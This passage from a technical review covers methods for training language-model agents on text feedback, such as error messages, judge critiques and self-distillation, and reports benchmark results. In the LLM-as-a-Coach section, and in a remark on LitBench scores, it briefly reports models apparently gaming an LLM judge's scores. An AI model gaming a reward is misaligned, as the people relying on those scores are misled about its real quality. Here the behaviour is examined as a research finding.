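All of these checks except the fixed rules rely on models to judge models, so people have to check at least a sample. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Lee and colleagues inspected 12 outputs by hand when they chose the final version of each policy. That is enough to notice a habit that appears in most outputs, such as stray full stops, but not a rarer one. Even if none of the 12 outputs had a given fault, as many as a quarter of all outputs could still have it.

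## How is text feedback used to train agents that are language models?

A language model can understand feedback before being trained to act on it. The small gridworld agents had to learn what "a grey box is blocking the way" meant for their next move, whereas an LLM already has a fair idea of what to do about a blocked path. If this difference matters, odd wording should hurt an LLM less than it hurt those agents, and whether a comment is true and useful should matter more. Experiments from 2026 mostly support the claim about usefulness but barely test the claim about wording. Most of them train models to answer questions or write code in one attempt, and only a few train agents that act over many steps.

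### Error messages as templates

When a program crashes, the interpreter fills in a template. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that names the error (a division by zero), the line and function where it happened, and the last input. The message is true because the program did crash there. Test results work the same way, and so does "The correct answer is A", where a program fills one slot from an answer key.

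These messages have the same strengths and weaknesses as BabyAI's templates. They are accurate and easy to generate, but an error message shows where the code failed, and the mistake may be a bad plan 50 lines earlier. A critique from an LLM judge can identify the bad plan, but it can also misidentify a correct line as the problem.

### Getting the first answer right

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that gets critiques during training but not afterwards. The learner, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answers a question. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, writes a critique, and the learner revises its answer. The test scores only the first answer, because users rarely want to critique a draft to get a good answer.

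Rewarding both answers usually does little for the first. The learner can earn more reward by getting better at using critiques, and that skill is useless when there is no critique. Song and colleagues therefore train the model to produce its revised answer straight away, a method they call self-distillation. It maximises the average of $wA$ over many revisions, where $A$ is the revision's reward minus a baseline and $w$ is the fraction

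$$w = \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x, y, c)}.$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the first answer, $c$ is the critique and $y'$ is the revision. When $A$ is positive, training makes the model more likely to write $y'$ after seeing only $x$.

The fraction corrects for the model having seen the critique when it wrote the revision. In theory, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ should be the probability of the revision given everything the model saw, which makes the estimate unbiased. But the fraction is a product over every token, so small differences compound. If each token in a 500-token revision is 1% less likely without the critique, the fraction is about 0.007, and if each is 1% more likely, it is about 145. A few revisions would then dominate the training.

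Song and colleagues avoid this by setting $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the model's current probability of the revision given only the question. The fraction is then always 1 at the moment of the update, and training makes good revisions more likely as first answers. This method is biased, but it was more stable and scored higher than the versions that kept the correction.

### When every revision succeeds

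The choice of baseline, the value subtracted from each reward, matters. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method for training LLMs on rewards, samples several answers to a question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The obvious way to apply this to revisions is to use the revisions' average reward.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. It then revises all eight answers using good critiques, so every revision is correct and earns a reward of 1.

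| Baseline | Average reward | $A$ for each revision |
|---|---|---|
| The eight revisions | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| The eight first answers | 0.25 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |

When the revisions are the baseline, the model learns nothing from eight correct answers, even though it still gets the question wrong three times out of four without help. It learns from all eight if the first answers are the baseline instead.

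This would happen often. If each revision succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ revisions get the same reward is $p^N + (1-p)^N$. For eight revisions, that is 0.8% when $p$ is 0.5, 66% when $p$ is 0.95, and 92% when $p$ is 0.99. The model would therefore learn less from the critiques as they got better. Song and colleagues use the first answers as the baseline, which clearly improved results on logic puzzles and mathematics.

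### Learning to write the critique

Their other method trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer, as some *FOSSIL* agents learned to predict their next message. Here the model predicts the actual words, by minimising

$$-\log \pi\big(c \mid f(x, y)\big)$$

where $c$ is the judge's critique and $f(x,y)$ is a prompt that contains the question and answer and asks for a critique. The model trains on this alongside the usual reward.

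Prediction helps most when the model almost never succeeds. On a puzzle called Binary Matrix, the untrained model solved 1 in 1,000 problems, so rewards alone would give it one success to learn from in about 1,000 attempts. It can learn from a critique after every failure. These are the success rates on first answers, in per cent:

| Task | Untrained | Rewards for single answers | Rewards for answers and revisions | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
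|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024, after training on DAPO | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The gains are very large on two of the puzzles and small in mathematics. AIME has 30 problems, so a three-point gain is about one more problem solved on average. Ordinary training on revisions generally leaves the first answer unchanged, but on Binary Matrix it raised success to 95%.

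In creative writing, self-distillation raised the score on LitBench from 4.2 to 8.8 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for rewards alone. On WritingBench, which covers many other kinds of writing, the same model's score rose only from 5.7 to 6.7. LLM judges gave both sets of scores, so part of the larger gain could come from learning to write in ways that one judge scores highly.

A model that has learned to predict critiques can also write its own at test time and use them to revise its answers. This worked better than using rewards to train the model to criticise itself, although the improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

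### One model as teacher and student

Hübotter and colleagues also want a model that does well without feedback. In their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the model answers a question, and the program then adds the feedback to the prompt. The same model recalculates the probability of every token in its original answer, rather than revising it. The model with the feedback is the teacher, and the model without it is the student.

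In their example, the task is to write a function that returns "all numbers from 1 to n". The model writes code that includes $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the tokens that extend the range to include $n$ become less likely, while most of the others hardly change. The training signal for a token $\hat{y}_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(\hat{y}_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(\hat{y}_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

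where $x$ is the question, $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. If the feedback cuts a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.09, the signal is $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$. If it leaves a token at 0.99, the signal is 0. GRPO would give every token in the faulty answer the same penalty. The extra cost is small, because scoring existing text is much faster than generating new text.

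Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, survey a family of such methods and trace them to the idea that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. If so, the method should need a model that understands feedback well, and Hübotter and colleagues found that it did. SDPO beat GRPO by a wide margin on the larger Qwen3 models and only slightly on the smaller ones, and it did worse than GRPO on the older 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

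### What error messages contribute

On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. But the feedback in SDPO contained more than error messages. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the program pasted that solution into the teacher's prompt too. Hübotter and colleagues separated the two in shorter training runs:

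| What the teacher saw | Problems the student solved |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| A correct solution from another attempt | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the student's original attempt in the prompt | 44.5% |

Error messages alone were no better than GRPO, though that figure comes from a slightly longer run. Adding them to the pasted solutions improved results by almost six points, so they must contain information the solutions lack. Showing the teacher the original attempt made results worse because it biased the teacher towards repeating that attempt.

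Error messages were more valuable on problems the model had never solved, where there was no solution to paste. Hübotter and colleagues trained the model separately on each of nine very hard problems. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without training and 35.6% for a long conversation that included the error messages. Reading the feedback once was far from enough, since the teacher's initial success rate was below 1% on almost all of these and some slightly easier problems. Even so, the messages gradually improved the model before it had received any reward.

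When the environment reports only whether an answer is right, SDPO relies entirely on pasted solutions. Across science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2% against GRPO's 66.6%. About 70% of that gain came from one model on chemistry, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO scored 56.7%. SDPO did worse than GRPO in three of the ten combinations of model and subject.

SDPO's advantage could come from having a separate signal for every token rather than from the feedback itself. A similar problem made McCallum and colleagues' 2023 results hard to interpret. Hübotter and colleagues tested this explanation for SDPO by averaging its signal into a single number for each answer. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so both the feedback's content and the per-token signal help.

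*Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Visual Feedback* (Dong, 2026) extended the method to code that draws charts, web pages and slides. The teacher receives a picture of the result and a table of defects, such as overlapping elements. If the code crashes, it receives the error message instead. The method also traces each defect to the statement that caused it and gives that statement more weight in training. The trained model scored 2.4 to 2.6 points higher than GRPO in all three domains. Dong did not test the table without the picture.

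### Training the teacher as well

In SDPO, nobody trains the teacher to interpret feedback. It improves only because it shares its weights with the student, and it may still miss subtle errors, much as a fixed critic goes stale. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, train it explicitly. Their method, VPD, gives each answer the score

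$$\tilde{r} = \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x, c)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

where $q$ is the teacher, which sees the feedback $c$, $\pi$ is the student, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training pushes this score above a running average for correct answers and below it for wrong ones. In other words, the teacher learns to use the feedback to tell good answers from bad ones. The student then learns from the teacher as in SDPO, with about five student updates for each teacher update.

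On LiveCodeBench, with error messages and test results as feedback, VPD reached 49.6%, SDPO 47.3% and GRPO 45.6%. SDPO led GRPO by only 1.7 points, compared with 7.6 in Hübotter and colleagues' experiment, mainly because GRPO scored higher here.

Li, Nijkamp and colleagues also used the learner's critiques of its own failed attempts, which provides the missing test of SDPO with judge comments. These are the average scores on science questions:

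| Model and method | Pasted solution | Self-written critique |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SDPO | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, VPD | 74.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SDPO | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, VPD | 77.2% | 78.1% |

GRPO scored 69.8% with the smaller model and 73.1% with the larger one. A pasted solution is similar to templated feedback because a program decides what goes into the slot, though a model wrote the solution. It did about as well as a critique, but a critique is available even when every attempt fails. If a model solves a question 5% of the time and gets eight tries, all eight will fail about two-thirds of the time, leaving no correct solution to paste.

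With base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, SDPO's performance fell almost to zero and VPD only delayed the collapse. Both also did worse than GRPO in mathematics. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong critique can reinforce wrong steps in a proof, where one bad step ruins the answer.

This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' gains in mathematics. Their critic was about 30 times the size of their learner, so its critiques may have been more accurate. Their method is also safer when a critique is wrong. It reinforces a revision only if it earns a higher reward than the average first answer, whereas SDPO moves the student towards the teacher even if the teacher misinterprets the problem.

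### Explaining a mistake or correcting it

An expert that can explain a mistake can usually also provide the right action. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies whether the explanation adds anything to the corrected action for agents that act over many steps. Small models acted as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop in the τ²-Bench benchmark, and bought products in WebShop. Gemma 4 31B then reviewed every step and wrote a critique and a corrected action for each wrong action.

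The training example keeps the agent's wrong action and adds a fixed message that says the action was incorrect and asks for a critique explaining why, along with a better action. The agent learns to write the critique, the corrected action, or both. At test time, the agent gets no such message and writes no critique.

| Agent and task | Untrained | Corrected action | Critique | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
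| Gemma 4 E2B, τ²-Bench | 24.5% | 37.0% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, τ²-Bench | 42.4% | 49.3% | 53.2% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, τ²-Bench | 65.1% | 67.0% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, τ²-Bench | 47.8% | 57.6% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, WebShop | 43.1% | 55.9% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, WebShop | 42.1% | 58.0% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 53.1% | 57.9% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
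| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, WebShop | 24.3% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 58.9% |

Training on critiques beat training on corrected actions in all eight cases, by an average of 5.0 points, or 3.1 without one outlier. The agents trained only on critiques were never trained on the right action for the steps they got wrong, although a critique that names the broken rule can make the right action fairly obvious.

A plausible reason is that an explanation applies to many situations, not just the one being corrected. For example, an agent that learns to issue a refund in one conversation may not learn to check eligibility first, but a critique can include that rule explicitly.

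Zeng and colleagues gave their critic privileged information, such as the reference actions and the marking criteria, and a detailed prompt about common kinds of mistake. Removing the privileged information lowered the agents' success by an average of 7.5 points, while replacing the detailed prompt with a minimal one lowered it by 2.7. The privileged information therefore helped more than the detailed prompt. The Gemma 4 31B results support this, because the same model was both critic and agent. The critic's only advantage was what it had been shown, and the agent still improved by 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop.

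Imitating the expert's successful attempts was less reliable than learning from critiques. On τ²-Bench, imitation worked slightly better for two of three small agents. On WebShop, all three scored between 15% and 19%, lower than before training. They apparently copied the expert's searching without learning when to stop, so they often ran out of turns before buying anything. Critiques avoided this problem, perhaps because they addressed the agents' actual mistakes.

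### Words or a score from the same judge

*FOSSIL* found that sentences and rewards from the same rules worked about equally well for small agents. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with language models on open-ended requests, such as writing a chapter of a travel guide. A judge assessed each answer against a rubric. In one version, the judge gave a score from 1 to 10, and the model was trained on that score with GRPO. In the other, the judge wrote general advice, such as using specific sensory details, and the model learned to answer as it would with that advice in its prompt.

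When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, training on advice worked better than training on scores on all five tests, by between half a point and 3.4 points. With GPT-4o as the judge, training on advice did better on four tests and worse on one. Training on scores improved results more on the training questions but less on new ones, which suggests reward hacking.

Ye and colleagues calculate that 1,024 tokens of advice can carry up to 17,600 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a score. They acknowledge that this is a limit on capacity and doesn't show much about how much of the advice is useful. Some of the benefit may also come from giving the model a target for every token instead of one score for the whole answer.

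### Kernel code, where feedback didn't help

Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, found the opposite with GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips and need to be fast. A 120-billion-parameter model trained briefly on five test tasks using SDPO. With feedback, the teacher's prompt reported whether the code compiled, whether it was correct and how fast it ran. It also included any error messages and a correct solution if there was one. The table shows the share of kernels that were both correct and faster than the reference code, for three random seeds:

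| Seed | With feedback | Without feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 35.6% | 38.8% | −3.2 |
| 43 | 18.8% | 23.8% | −5.0 |
| 44 | 24.4% | 28.8% | −4.4 |
| Mean | 26.3% | 30.4% | −4.1 |

The standard deviation across seeds is about 8 points in each column, twice the gap between the two methods. But the seed affected both methods alike, and feedback did worse by a similar amount every time. If the runs with the same seed are true pairs, the difference is more consistent than it appears from the averages. Still, there are only three pairs, and all three differences would be in the same direction one time in four by chance alone.

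A bigger reason for caution is that the training failed either way. The model scored 39.8% on these tasks with no extra training. Barnes explains that the updates made the model too confident in mediocre solutions, and found the same problem when the model was trained on rewards alone. The experiment therefore shows that feedback did not fix a bad training method, not that feedback is harmful.

The content of the messages may also explain the result. By the end of its earlier training, the model wrote correct code 98.4% of the time, so there were probably few errors to report. A message like "Correct, 0.9 times the reference speed" doesn't indicate how to make the code faster. A pasted solution that was correct but slow could even have made things worse. On Hübotter and colleagues' hard programming problems, by contrast, nearly every attempt failed, and each error message described something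 that needed fixing. Barnes's own explanation is that feedback becomes redundant when the reward already measures speed precisely.

### Fixed text against written critiques

Few experiments compare fixed-format feedback with model-written feedback on the same task and with the same reward, and none of those below keeps the content the same:

| Study | Fixed-format text | Model-written text | Result |
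|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | A sentence stating whether the answer was correct | Critique by a larger model | The critique was better |
| Li, Nijkamp and colleagues | A solution pasted from another attempt | Critique by the learner | About equal |
| Zeng and colleagues | A message that the action was wrong, then the right action | The same, with a critique in between | The critique added 7 points on average |

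Song and colleagues' fixed sentence, "Your previous answer was {correct/incorrect}", is a weak baseline because it contains at most one bit of information. It may have contained none, since their training normally stops once an answer is correct, in which case the model would have read "incorrect" before every revision. A template that names the faulty step would be a fairer baseline.

In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher trains a smaller student in mathematics. The usual approach, where the teacher scores each token of the student's solution, becomes unreliable once the student makes a mistake. On problems it could usually solve, the teacher succeeded 82% of the time when it started afresh but only 29% when it continued from late in a faulty solution. But it could still recognise mistakes, and 73% to 81% of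 the errors it flagged were real, however badly the solution had gone wrong.

The method, CriticOPD, therefore has the teacher list the errors. A program cuts the student's solution off after the last one, and the student rewrites the rest with the critique and the correct answer in view. The student then learns to produce this ending without seeing either. Averaged over six benchmarks, this raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 50.1% with the usual approach to 54.7%. Changing what the student saw had these effects:

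| Feedback | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Critique without the correct answer | −0.85 |
| A generic message | −1.46 |
| Correct answer without the critique | −5.90 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, and differences under about half a point could be noise. The fixed, generic message kept about two-thirds of the gain, but the cut point in the solution apparently still came from the teacher's critique, so the student was already restarting from the right place. This fits Xu and colleagues' theory that most of the value of feedback comes from locating the mistake.

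Giving the correct answer as feedback worked worse than a message with no specific content, and even worse than the usual training. The student probably learned to state the answer without working it out. Pasted solutions avoid this because they include the reasoning. For a learner that understands language, then, feedback has to help with the step the learner got wrong as well as be true.

A critique has to be accurate about that step too, and small models are less reliable at this. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) tested whether models find the real error when they criticise their own work. A 32-billion-parameter model found it on all three tasks, but a 7-billion-parameter model found it only on the two mathematical ones. *What and When to Distill* (2026) had judge models condense an agent's record into a short diagnosis. A 7-billion-parameter judge was useful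 in ALFWorld's household tasks but much weaker in WebShop, where it may not have kept track of which earlier choices caused the failure.

Longer feedback isn't necessarily better. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model to judge answers. Short reasons for preferring one answer raised its accuracy to 77.7%, while much longer generated rubrics reached 75.6%, perhaps because they included criteria that had little to do with the preference.

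There is less evidence on the effect of wording. Hübotter and colleagues report that small changes to the phrasing of the prompt around the feedback made little difference. This is consistent with LLMs coping easily with unfamiliar phrasing, but the error messages inside the prompt stayed the same. A direct test would reword the feedback itself without changing its content, as Xi and colleagues did for their small agents. No published experiment seems to have done this with a language model as the learner.
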